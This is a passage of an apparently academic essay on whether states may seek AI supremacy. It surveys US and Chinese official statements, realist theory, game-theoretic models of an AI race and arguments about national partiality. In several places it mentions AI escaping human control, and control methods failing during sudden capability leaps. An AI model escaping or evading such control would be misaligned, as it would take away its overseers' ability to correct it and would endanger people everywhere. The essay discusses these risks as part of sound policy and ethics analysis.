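# The Ethics of Pursuing National Supremacy in Advanced AI

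## What does it mean for a state to seek supremacy in advanced AI?

A state seeks AI supremacy when it tries to use artificial intelligence to get so far ahead of every other country that none could resist it. American officials, the heads of several AI companies and a number of strategy writers describe AI as a race between the United States and China, and some expect the winner to gain that kind of power. Whether any state may seek such power is an ethical question that involves older disputes about war, empire and what countries owe to people outside their borders.

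Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI at least as able as the most competent people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that such a system could act on its own over long periods to pursue complicated goals. Superintelligence is AI far more able than people at nearly all of those tasks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs or fieldmice. AGI could lead quickly to superintelligence, because AI systems that do AI research can help build successors that do it better. An intelligence explosion is a runaway version of this process.

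In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead, in technology and other areas, large enough to let its holder dominate the whole world. The definition concerns what the holder could do, so a government that had such an advantage but left other countries in peace would still meet it. The advantage is also relative to other countries, so no AI system, however capable, gives it to a country whose rivals all have the same system.

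### Keeping up, leading, and supremacy

"Winning the AI race" can mean at least three things, which differ in what they take from other countries. A state that wants to keep up seeks AI good enough that no rival can coerce it, which every country could have at once. A state that wants to lead seeks better AI than anyone else has, along with the income, influence over technical standards and military edge that better AI brings. Only one country can lead, but the others can still refuse its demands. Taiwan, for example, has led the world in making advanced chips for years, and no country has had to obey it as a result. A state that wants supremacy seeks a decisive strategic advantage, so its goal is to make other countries unable to resist it.

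Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out in a footnote that only supremacy gives a race a finishing line. There is no GDP race, for example, because economies grow at different rates without any of them ever winning. Coming second is also much less frightening when no country can gain a decisive advantage, since the countries behind may catch up and can resist the leader together in the meantime.

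Seeking a lead in advanced AI can need a defence, as seeking supremacy does, because a lead can grow into a decisive advantage without anyone deciding that it should. If the size of the gap is what matters, a government that tries to widen its lead without limit is pursuing supremacy, whatever it calls the policy.

### What governments have said

American officials mostly describe a lead in AI, but in language better suited to supremacy. An early example is the *2024 Report to Congress* of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, published on 19 November 2024. The commission advises Congress on the security implications of trade with China, and all 12 members voted for the report. Its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, with a defence rating that would give AI supplies national priority. The stated goal, "U.S.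 AGI leadership", describes a lead, but the comparison suggests supremacy, because the Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs and no other country had one for four years. The commission also counted as AGI only systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is already close to superintelligence in the usual sense.

The language was stronger by July 2025, when the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). It opens with a statement by President Donald Trump that national security requires the United States "to achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Read literally, that is supremacy, or very near it. The introduction, reprinted in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) with comments by researchers at the Washington think tank, is more moderate. It describes a "race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence"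 in which the winner gains the power to set standards, along with economic and military benefits. Dominance *in* AI is like a company's dominance in a market, whereas Bostrom was defining dominance over the world, for which AI would be a means. The plan's precedent is the space race, which the United States won without gaining any power to command the Soviet Union, and the plan calls for America "and its allies" to win this one.

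CNAS researcher Vivek Chilukuri wrote that a public call for dominance is in tension with the hope that allies will build on American technology, when foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud providers. Secretary of State Marco Rubio seems to have seen no such tension. He called winning "non-negotiable" and wanted the world to keep running on American technology, according to *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*, a summary by the law firm Katten. The plan as a whole supports holding a lead, but Trump's sentence at the front goes further.

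In September 2026, a day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down, Trump said that America was ahead and added, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). He was talking about keeping a lead, but "whoever wins AI wins" also implies an end point, after which the outcome is settled. On 14 September he posted "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and argued that China would gain most from a slowdown, according to *Trump tells Americans not to ‘kill the golden goose’* (2026).

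On 22 September, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly much the same and said the United States led China by "a lot", as Innocent (2026) reports in *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*. World domination is the headline writer's interpretation. In the passages Innocent quotes, Trump does not say what the winner would win, so the slogan could mean supremacy or a large share of the world's software market.

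In the same speech, Trump announced that American government documents would from now on call artificial intelligence "super intelligence" (Stan, 2026, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*). The term already has a narrower technical meaning, which is machines far more intelligent than people. On 4 October, Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (ABC News, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal*). Under the new usage, this means staying ahead in AI of every kind, and it should not be read as a plan to build superintelligence in the technical sense.

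Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, has been more explicit about the consequences of losing. In June 2026 he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September he went further, saying that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). He listed the $1.5 trillion defence budget among the things that would then cease to matter, according to the Chinese-language news site 华侨网 (*贝森特：如果美国AI输给中国，其他一切都白搭了*, 2026).

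Taken at face value, Bessent's remark means that American arms could not protect the country from a China with better AI, which would make a Chinese lead decisive. His stated aim is only to stay ahead. But his remark also implies that an American lead would be decisive, since the same advantage would presumably work for either country.

By November, Bessent's tone had changed. On the 10th he told an audience in New York that the two governments would open a dialogue on shared risks and had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The two countries would continue to compete. Such cooperation fits a contest for the lead better than a bid for supremacy, though it requires so little that a state pursuing either might agree to it.

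Chinese officials talk differently. On 19 May 2026, after a visit by Trump, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China and the United States, as two major AI powers, should work together to develop and govern AI for the common good of the international community. The Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) reported his remarks in *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026). Guo did not call for a Chinese lead or supremacy; at most, he assumed that China keeps up. However, a spokesman's diplomatic remarks are weak evidence of what a government intends.

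The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission wrote in 2024 that Beijing wants global dominance in key industries, including AI, and wants to displace the United States as the leading power. This is a rival's description of an aim to take the lead. The Commission also accused China of seeking "multipolarization", which it took to mean a world where the democracies are weaker and China, Russia and others can threaten their neighbours freely. Even that world would have several centres of power, so no single state could overrule all the rest. Rendall and colleagues judged in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

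Plain statements that leading in advanced AI would be decisive come from outside government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage" and that the survival of the free world would be at stake. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say his essay captures the essence of the case for racing, and note that it has reportedly influenced American policy circles. They add that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei have both tied the prospects of a more democratic world to democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do.

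### The assumptions behind racing

Someone who urges a country to race usually leaves part of the reasoning unspoken. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, two philosophers who oppose racing, have tried to set it all out. By their definition an actor races to AGI if the wish to get there first is the main thing driving its decisions about frontier AI. Two policies follow, unless something weightier stands in the way: accept no rules at home that would slow the work, and slow the competitors' work where possible. Racing in this sense includes a willingness to give up some safety for speed. They find four assumptions underneath:

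1. AGI is feasible soon. If it lay a century off, few people would see a reason to hurry.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage. AGI could do most or all labour, and large numbers of such systems working together could speed up science and industry enormously. Economic and technological superiority would then turn into military superiority.
3. It matters greatly who holds that advantage. The common fear is that an authoritarian state would make its rule worldwide and lasting, and put an end to free elections.
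4. A rival is racing already, or probably will. Otherwise one could take one's time.

Of the four assumptions, the one about timing is the best supported. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated timelines have shortened quickly since then. Many people now expect AGI within ten years, and a few think it has already arrived.

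The assumption about who holds the advantage gives a reason to keep a tyrannical state from getting decisive power, but not a reason to seek that power oneself, because a world in which nobody had it would avoid the danger just as well. To justify seeking it, advocates of racing must also claim that somebody is bound to get it.

Perhaps no state will achieve supremacy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask the reader to imagine AI capability as a series of numbered levels. Advocates of racing seem to picture some level at which a country could overpower any rival even one level below. But progress may be smoother than that. A country with level-30 systems might overwhelm a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. In that case, the leader would need to stay far ahead, not just reach a given level first. A large lead is hard to keep because catching up may be easier than pushing ahead, and foreign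 spies can steal the trained models. A country that expects to be subjugated may also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

The political scientist James Fearon, cited by Rendall and colleagues, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even from an opponent with superintelligence. But AI that finds better ways to build AI might quickly open a wide gap, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open whether a state could achieve supremacy. The ethical debate doesn't need to settle this, because other countries may have a complaint about a government's attempt even if it turns out to be unable to succeed.

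### Interest and right

That reconstruction concerns only what would serve the country that races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attack the view that racing is in a nation's own interest, arguing that it is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. They separate this view from the claim that a state *morally* ought to race. On a cosmopolitan morality, which counts every person equally whatever their country, the moral claim holds only if that state's victory would be much better for the world. An advocate might argue, for example, that liberal democracies are far less likely to abuse a decisive advantage, since they might leave other states largely alone or spread liberal democracy.

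Whether seeking AI supremacy is in a state's interest does not settle whether it is morally permissible, because an act can benefit one country and wrong another. A state might gain from seizing a weaker neighbour's water, but the gain would not justify the seizure. Similarly, a payoff table for two rivals does not show whether either may take what it stands to gain. The distinction is especially clear with AI supremacy, because the benefit that makes racing look prudent is the ability to dominate everyone else, which itself needs a moral defence.

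Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that their self-interest argument against racing also defeats the moral case for it. This is partly right, because they define a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 100 million people, or something comparably bad, and a higher chance of that is bad for the world as well as for the country that raced. But their argument depends on the race being likely to go wrong. If the AI systems stay under control, the rival does not strike, and one state gains supremacy, the objection from self-interest loses most of its force, while the moral question is at its most serious. Conversely, if racing were the only way to save other peoples from a worldwide tyranny, a state might have a duty to race even if it would be worse off.

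Several kinds of moral reason bear on whether a state should seek supremacy in advanced AI. One is the consequences for people everywhere if the state raced and if it won, including diseases cured sooner as well as wars. Another is rights, which are claims that a person or a people holds against certain treatment, even when that treatment would do good on balance. Special ties, such as shared citizenship, may allow or even require a government to do more for its own people than for strangers. Legitimacy concerns who has the standing to decide. An elected government may have authority over its citizens but none over the foreigners whose future it would be settling. Even if a state showed that its supremacy would make the world richer and safer, that would not show whether those foreigners have a right to refuse.

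## Does morality apply to competition between great powers?

Whether foreigners have a right to refuse matters only if moral rules apply to what great powers do to each other, and realists have long doubted that they do. Realists hold that power and survival govern how states act, a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* traces to Thucydides, Machiavelli and Hobbes. They disagree about ethics. Some claim only that states will not behave morally. Others claim that no moral rules bind states, because no government stands above them to enforce any. Still others think that leaders do have moral duties, and that the first is to keep the nation alive. These three claims need different evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the rest.

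### Will states act morally?

In 416 BC Athens sent a force to Melos, a small island that wanted to keep its independence, and offered it surrender or destruction. Thucydides, the historian of the war between Athens and Sparta, presents a debate between the two sides. The Athenian envoys ask the Melians to leave justice out of the discussion. They say that justice applies only between parties "under equal compulsion", and that otherwise the strong get what they can and the weak have to accept it. The Melians answer that respecting justice is useful to everybody in the long run, and that the gods and the Spartans will help them. No help came, and the Athenians took the island, killed the men and sold the women and children into slavery.

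The envoys' speech has held up fairly well as a forecast of how strong states behave. Kenneth Waltz explained the pattern in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) without assuming that anyone is wicked. No world government protects states, so each has to protect itself, and those that neglect this tend to suffer. But Waltz also argued that states mostly want to keep their position, and that they ally against any state that grows too strong.

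John Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) argues that great powers look for every good chance to gain on their rivals, a theory called "offensive" realism. No state can be sure what the others intend, so the safest position is to be the strongest. Mearsheimer thought it practically impossible to dominate the whole world, mainly because it is hard to move armies across oceans, but he made an exception for a state with clear nuclear superiority over everyone else. A decisive strategic advantage from AI would be a similar exception.

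But states do sometimes hold back. Eleven years before Melos, the Athenian assembly voted to kill every man in the rebel city of Mytilene. The next day the Athenians felt that the decree was cruel, debated it again and reversed it. The ship carrying the new order arrived just in time to prevent the massacre. Michael Walzer uses the case in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) to argue that Athens had a choice at Melos too, though the speaker who won the second debate argued from Athenian interests, so the case also partly supports realism. In modern times, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a taboo against nuclear weapons is part of the reason nobody has used one in war since 1945. American officials seriously considered using them in Korea in 1953 but hardly considered it in the Gulf War of 1991, even though Iraq had none.

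Even a perfect forecast of how states behave would not show that their behavior is morally permissible. If all governments in history had broken treaties whenever they benefited from doing so, breaking them could still be wrong. A forecast can help a government judge how far it can safely trust its rivals, and a policy that relied on their goodwill would be irresponsible if they had none. Mearsheimer himself says that states *should* follow his theory because that is the best way to survive, and he admits that they sometimes fail to. This advice makes sense only if states can choose how to act.

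### Do moral rules need a world government?

The envoys also made a stronger claim, that justice has no place between states that no common law compels. The best-known support comes from Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes thought that where there is no common power, everyone has a right to everything, and even people who want only safety have reason to strike first, since they cannot tell who else will. He wrote little about states, but he did say they try to "subdue and weaken their neighbors" for their own security. On this view, a state that kept moral rules in such a world would make itself prey, which nobody has a duty to do.

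In *Political Theory and International Relations*, Beitz (1999, first published 1979) rejects this Hobbesian picture as inaccurate about the world and misleading as theory. Hobbes's people are roughly equal in strength, since even the weakest can kill the strongest in his sleep, and none of them can expect the others to keep an agreement. States are very unequal, depend on each other's trade and keep most of their treaties most of the time. E-International Relations' *The Dilemma of Cosmopolitanism and State Sovereignty* summarises Beitz's shorter answer to the sceptic, which is that anyone who holds that states are free of moral limits must hold the same about individuals. The absence of police does not free states from those limits, just as it does not permit two hikers a week's walk from the nearest town to rob each other.

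I think Beitz's short answer refutes the blanket claim that morality doesn't apply to competition between great powers, but not the narrower claim that a duty of restraint lapses when nobody else will observe it.

Hobbes is milder on this question than his reputation suggests. The National Interest's *What Hobbes Really Said* calls the picture of him as an ultra-realist a "theoretical straw man". The first law of nature in *Leviathan* tells everyone to seek peace "as far as he has hope of obtaining it", and to turn to war only when he cannot obtain it. Applied to AI, this law would allow a government to refuse to hold back alone, but would require it to find out whether its rivals would hold back too.

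Hobbes's argument excuses states from moral constraints because they are vulnerable to one another. A state with a decisive strategic advantage would have nothing to fear from the others, so the argument might excuse its bid for supremacy but could not excuse what it did afterwards.

Marshall Cohen, in *Moral Skepticism and International Relations* (1984), adds that realists often attack a very crude morality, with rules such as "never deceive" and "never use force". These rules fit private life as badly as they fit foreign policy. A moral code can allow for self-defence and for an opponent's bad faith.

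### National survival as a moral duty

Hans Morgenthau, the best-known realist of the mid-twentieth century, accepted that morality applies to states. In *Politics Among Nations* (1948) he wrote that a private person may sacrifice himself for a principle, but a statesman has no right to sacrifice the people in his care. He called national survival a moral principle. Dunne and Schmidt (2014) report a related defence of reasons of state, which holds that the state is a moral force because it makes an ethical community possible inside its borders.

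The most serious realist claim is that leaders owe their citizens survival. This is a moral claim, so it needs a moral defence. If leaders have this duty because their citizens' lives and institutions have value, then other people's lives and institutions have value too, and realists need a further argument to say how much less they should count. Every leader also has the same duty, so China's leaders would have as much reason to prevent American supremacy as America's leaders have to prevent Chinese supremacy, and the duty cannot settle who ought to win.

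The term "survival" can also easily be stretched to cover lesser interests. Melos was no real threat to Athens, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and destroying it did not save Athens from losing the war. A country that comes second in AI might lose markets, influence or its independence, but only the loss of independence is plausibly a matter of survival.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which the United States could build superintelligence now, with a 10% chance of losing control of it and endangering the human species. If it does not, there is a 20% chance that China will build it and that the result will be either loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A government that considers subjection to China no better than extinction will build, because 10% is the lower risk. Everyone else would weigh these outcomes very differently.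 The American physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the fear that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". A threat to a nation's survival may excuse some wrongs, but a leader who gambles with extinction needs to explain why the rest of humanity should bear the risk.

### "AGI realism" and offensive realism

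Leopold Aschenbrenner calls his position "AGI realism" in *V. Parting Thoughts*, the closing chapter of *Situational Awareness*. It has three tenets: superintelligence is a matter of national security, America must lead, and "we need to not screw it up". He grants that AI could escape human control or that people could use it to destroy each other, but he thinks these dangers are manageable. He wants America to lead because, he writes, "the torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first".

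Unlike the Athenian envoys, Aschenbrenner appeals to a moral value, liberty, to explain why one side's victory would be better than the other's. Tinnirello, in *Offensive realism and the insecure structure of the international system*, is closer to Mearsheimer. He sees a strong likelihood that states will use AI for war, which is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's principle that superintelligence should serve all humanity. On an offensive realist view, insecurity pushes China as much as the United States to seek hegemony, whatever principles their engineers sign. Offensive realism might therefore explain a race, but it gives people outside America no reason to hope that America wins. Aschenbrenner does give them a reason, but it rests on a moral value rather than on realism.

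*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Aschenbrenner's story is "performative" because presenting AI as a matter of national security helps create the dangerous world he says he is only describing. The essay draws on Nathan Sears, who argued that governments failed to remove threats to humanity in the twentieth century because appeals to national defence prevailed over appeals to common danger. One essay series can hardly start an arms race by itself, and the objection would be much weaker if China were going to race anyway.

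### "If we do not build it, they will"

Aschenbrenner opens his chapter with James Chadwick, the physicist whose 1941 report for the British government helped to start the Manhattan Project. Chadwick recalled that in the spring of that year he realised a nuclear bomb was "inevitable", because everybody would soon have the same ideas and some country would act on them. He may have been right about the physics, but Germany, the rival that made the matter urgent, never came close to a bomb, and the Soviet Union built its own with the help of secrets from the American project.

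Inevitability removes blame in some cases. Suppose a rival will build the same system on the same date, and the danger to the world is the same whether one state builds it or two. Then the second builder makes nobody worse off, and critics can object only to its taking part, an objection more familiar from debates about individual scientists. Real cases rarely meet those conditions. A state that brings the date forward by three years is responsible for the loss of that time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

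Often the rival's choice also depends on one's own. If Washington builds advanced AI because Beijing will, and Beijing builds it because Washington will, each government is right about the other's policy, but both still have a choice. Walzer notes that "necessary" can mean either unavoidable or indispensable. Historians may be able to say afterwards that something was unavoidable, but leaders at the time are arguing about whether it is indispensable, and they can get that wrong.

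The evidence that a rival will race regardless of what others do is weak. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no real race to AGI was under way, because governments were putting relatively little money into frontier systems, talent still moved between countries, and many leading models were free to download. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no evidence in China's public rhetoric or investments that it was racing to AGI. However, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, though a company's plan is weaker evidence than a government's. If China is undecided, an American race could lead it to race too.

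Even if a rival were certain to race, a state could justifiably do only what was needed to meet the threat, which might be no more than keeping up.

### The payoffs

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the case for racing as a game between two states. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If one races alone, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does (4 beats 3, and 2 beats 0), yet both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

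The table leaves out the chance that racing ends in catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe replaces each state's payoff with −20, and has a 10% chance of happening if only one state races. The expected payoff is then 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 20 = 1.6 for the state that races and −2 for the state that holds back. If both race, the result depends on how much danger the second racer adds. All these figures are illustrative.

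| | No catastrophe | 15% risk if both race | 20% risk if both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races | racer 4, other 0 | racer 1.6, other −2 | racer 1.6, other −2 |
| Both race | 2 each | −1.3 each | −2.4 each |

At 15%, each state does best by matching what it expects its rival to do, so the outcome depends on trust. If the rival holds back, holding back yields 3 and racing yields 1.6. If the rival races, racing yields −1.3 and holding back yields −2. Above about 18%, holding back is best whatever the rival does.

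Small changes in the assumptions therefore matter a lot. If a lone racer had even a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe this bad, the game would no longer be a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum instead lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the risks, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because supremacy is doubtful. With these payoffs, a state still never does worse by racing than by holding back, and it does better if its rival races. Their argument then depends on the claim that restraint by one state makes restraint by the other more likely.

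### Three models of the race

Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is a trust problem, using premises that advocates of racing accept. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. A rival that foresaw such an advantage would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. The rival might hold back because it did not understand the stakes, but then it would not be racing either. It might hold back because it did not know how far the project had got, but a project that size is hard to hide. Or it might expect to win, in which case the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety. Espionage makes the problem worse, because a rival that can steal the system erases the lead, and one that cannot has more reason to attack.

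A project that escaped attack could still go wrong. Only a very sudden leap in AI ability would produce a decisive advantage before other states could react, and methods of controlling AI are most likely to fail during sudden leaps. If those methods worked, the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their own country's courts and voters as over foreign armies.

In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative table, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing 1, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. In the worked game above, at 15%, the threshold is one in three. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still be good enough. Katzke and Futerman admit that arms control usually fails because inspections thorough enough to reassure a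 rival also reveal military secrets. They think superintelligence is an easier case, since the data centres are visible and nothing in the civilian economy depends on the project yet. That advantage may not last, because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in discussing deterrence, better chips and algorithms will eventually make giant data centres unnecessary.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* how bad losing control would have to be before self-interested states paused. In their model, a winner that paused never causes a catastrophe, while a winner that raced causes one 15% of the time. The states may both pause, both race, or face a trust problem, or the leader may pause while the laggard races. The outcome depends on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, uncertainty about the technology, and how bad a catastrophe would be compared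 with the value of a safe win.

The formulas imply that, in a winner-takes-all contest between two equal powers with little uncertainty, a mutual pause is stable once losing control is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Once it is about 8.9 times as bad, pausing is each power's best choice whatever its rival does. If the uncertainty doubles, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither power can count on winning a sprint.

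Anyone who takes extinction seriously will think it far outweighs nine safe wins, but the model depends on how governments see it. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, but they think it is growing, and cite expert warnings, polls and the new AI safety institutes, mostly from 2023 and 2024. Their 15% is also uncertain, because it is based on surveys of how likely researchers think disaster is, which is different from the risk that racing adds. In *The Selfish Moratorium*, a plainer version of the argument from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, they say that moral appeals have "consistently failed to move the strategic needle". This is the descriptive realist claim again, used here to support a pause.

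Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much darker result: once a race is under way, the size of the catastrophe makes no difference to whether states race. Let *V* be the value of working AGI, *π* the chance that it is safe, *D* the cost of ruin and *I* the cost of deploying it. If the winner takes everything, the two possible positions are worth:

- deploying first: *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
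- letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − *π*)*D*

The ruin term is the same in both, so it cancels, and going first is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*. But deployment is worth its risks only when *πV* is greater than *I* + (1 − *π*)*D*. Tan calls the gap between these thresholds the "suicide region". For example, if *π* is 0.8, *I* is 1 and *D* is 20, a state will deploy if AGI is worth more than 1.25, although the risk is worth taking only if AGI is worth more than 6.25. If *D* rises to 100, the second threshold rises to 26.25 while the first stays at 1.25.

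Two assumptions produce this result. The first is that the rival will deploy, so neither state can choose a world in which nobody does. The second is that a state that waits has no effect on the danger. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, however, a careful state facing an equal, racing rival still has about an 18% chance of getting there first. This cuts the overall risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%, so the harm from ruin no longer cancels out. Tan acknowledges that a RAND model in which states choose before the race begins can produce stable cooperation. His model may describe the last stage of a race well, but it is a poor argument for entering one.

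Tan also finds that a state has an extra motive to hurry if it believes it would build advanced AI more safely than its rival, and that this motive grows with its fear of disaster. Both rivals can believe this, though at least one must be wrong.

Tan measures the race's harm to society by imagining a benevolent planner who counts the harm of ruin twice, once for each racer. If the racers are the United States and China, about four-fifths of the people a global catastrophe would affect live in neither country, and none of the three models includes a payoff for them.

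## How far may a government favour its own citizens?

A government that ignores foreigners' interests when making decisions about AI needs a reason, and the obvious one is that it works for its own people. Nearly everybody accepts some national partiality, which means giving compatriots' interests more weight than foreigners'. Few people think it is wrong for the British health service to treat patients in Leeds and leave those in Lagos to the Nigerian one. Jeff McMahan, in *The Limits of National Partiality*, places favouring compatriots somewhere between favouring one's own children, which almost everyone thinks parents should do, and favouring one's own race, which almost everyone condemns.

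McMahan refuses to discuss the view that only one's own nation may put itself first and that the others have a duty to submit. He considers only principles that every nation could use, so partiality permits China to do whatever it permits the United States to do. How much it permits depends on what makes compatriots special.

### What makes compatriots special

The philosopher David Miller gives the best-known defence of national ties. In *In Defence of Nationality* (1993), he argues that national identity is properly part of who a person is, that it creates limited obligations to fellow nationals, and that it supports a nation's claim to govern itself. *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots* (Miller, 2005) explains where the obligations come from. It argues that a relationship creates special duties if it is valuable in itself, does not rest on injustice, and could not work without those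 duties. For example, two people who felt no duty to help each other would hardly be friends. Miller thinks nations are similar, because democracy and social justice depend on citizens who will make sacrifices for one another.

On this view, a government could fund AI that works well in Welsh or Hungarian, retrain its own displaced workers before anyone else's, and refuse to depend on foreign systems. But a government that defends its AI programme by appealing to self-determination would have trouble justifying the pursuit of supremacy, because every nation has a claim to govern itself and supremacy would give one government the power to overrule all the others.

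Critics reply that nobody chooses a nationality. Thomas Pogge called it "just one further deep contingency", like race or social class, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013). In a reply to Nils Holtug, republished as *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, Miller argues that calling membership morally arbitrary assumes that it cannot be a source of duties, which is the point in dispute. Miller seems right, since children do not choose their parents either, and few people conclude that parents and children owe each other nothing special.

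McMahan has a different objection, that most compatriots are strangers to one another, and the values or character they supposedly share are missing in many of them and present in many foreigners. He bases national duties instead on fair play and gratitude. People who benefit from a common effort should do their part in it, and they owe something to the nation that gave them a language, institutions and much else. A government that taxes its AI companies to pay for schools could say it is collecting such a debt, since those companies relied on the country's universities, courts and power grid.

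Thomas Hurka argues in *The justification of national partiality* that a shared history of doing good or suffering together makes it right for people to care more about each other than about others. Citizens who have built and paid for a public health system have such a history, even though most of them have never met. Partners in a crime do not, because what they did together was bad. Hurka's view would let a country whose taxpayers had funded decades of computer science give its citizens the first benefits of AI. But a Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, a Taiwanese company makes most of those chips, and people all over the world wrote the text that American companies use to train their models. If doing good together creates special claims, some of these foreigners have a claim too.

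Michael Blake (2001), in *Distributive justice, state coercion, and autonomy*, argues that because a state forces people to obey its laws, including the property and tax laws that help decide who gets rich, it must justify those laws to everyone it coerces. He concludes that economic inequality matters among people living under the same state, but not between them and foreigners. Nagel (2005), in *The Problem of global justice*, takes a similar view but adds that citizens are supposed to jointly make the laws that bind them. He thinks foreigners still have a claim to relief from extreme suffering and to protection of their basic rights, but that beyond this, governments may bargain for their own side.

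These two views permit a great deal of inequality. If AI doubled American incomes and left Kenyan incomes where they were, neither Blake nor Nagel would consider the gap itself unjust. The United States could pay an AI dividend only to its own residents and bargain hard over the price of chips. But both men are writing about how wealth is shared, and their arguments for letting a country keep more of it don't justify putting foreigners in danger.

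The argument from coercion also applies differently to a state that achieves supremacy. Blake confines equality to citizens because the state does not coerce foreigners in the same way. If a supreme state in effect made laws for the rest of the world, it would coerce everybody and owe everybody the kind of justification it now owes its citizens. The result is less clear on Nagel's view, because foreigners would have to obey the rules without even supposedly having made them. Valentini (2009) also starts from coercion, using it to look for a position between applying liberal justice to the whole world and limiting it to each state.

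### Goodin's division of labour

Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, denies that duties to compatriots are fundamental. He argues that everyone has the same general duties to everyone else, but that people often fulfil them better by dividing the work. If a hundred bathers all dive in to help a struggling swimmer, they will get in each other's way and several may drown, so a beach appoints a lifeguard. A hospital assigns each patient a particular doctor because patients would do badly if every doctor spent a few seconds a day on each of them. Goodin thinks that national borders likewise divide up responsibility, giving each government particular people to look after for the good of people everywhere.

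A government could accept this and still concentrate on protecting its own citizens from AI-enabled crime, unemployment or attack, while other governments did the same for theirs. But in Goodin's analogy, a doctor may concentrate on her own patients only if the other patients have doctors too. If the hospital forgets to assign someone a doctor, the whole staff is responsible for that patient. Goodin argues that all states are likewise responsible for refugees and for people whose own state cannot protect them, and that states with too few resources to protect their citizens should get more. He thought the world of 1988 fell so far short of these conditions that it was often, "perhaps ordinarily", wrong to put compatriots first.

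A government may favour its own citizens only while everyone else has a capable protector. A bid for supremacy violates this condition. If one state gained a decisive strategic advantage, no other government could protect its people against that state, and the winner would lose its justification for favouring its own citizens.

A government seeking supremacy might offer to protect everyone itself. Goodin discusses a similar case, in which a poor state volunteers to become the colony of a rich one. Under his theory, this would be acceptable only if the citizens had no strong interest in running their own affairs and the coloniser really served their interests. He suspects that the idea seems absurd because people doubt that both conditions would be met. Supremacy is harder to defend than his example because the countries under it would not have volunteered.

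### Helping compatriots and harming foreigners

Partiality is easiest to justify when people are giving out benefits. In McMahan's example, a parent buys her child an expensive present, though the money would do more good if spent on toys for poorer children. Most people also think she may save her own child's life rather than the lives of two children she doesn't know. But she may not kill an innocent child for organs, even to save the lives of two of her own children. McMahan thinks the limits on a government's partiality are stricter still, because ties between compatriots are weaker than family ties.

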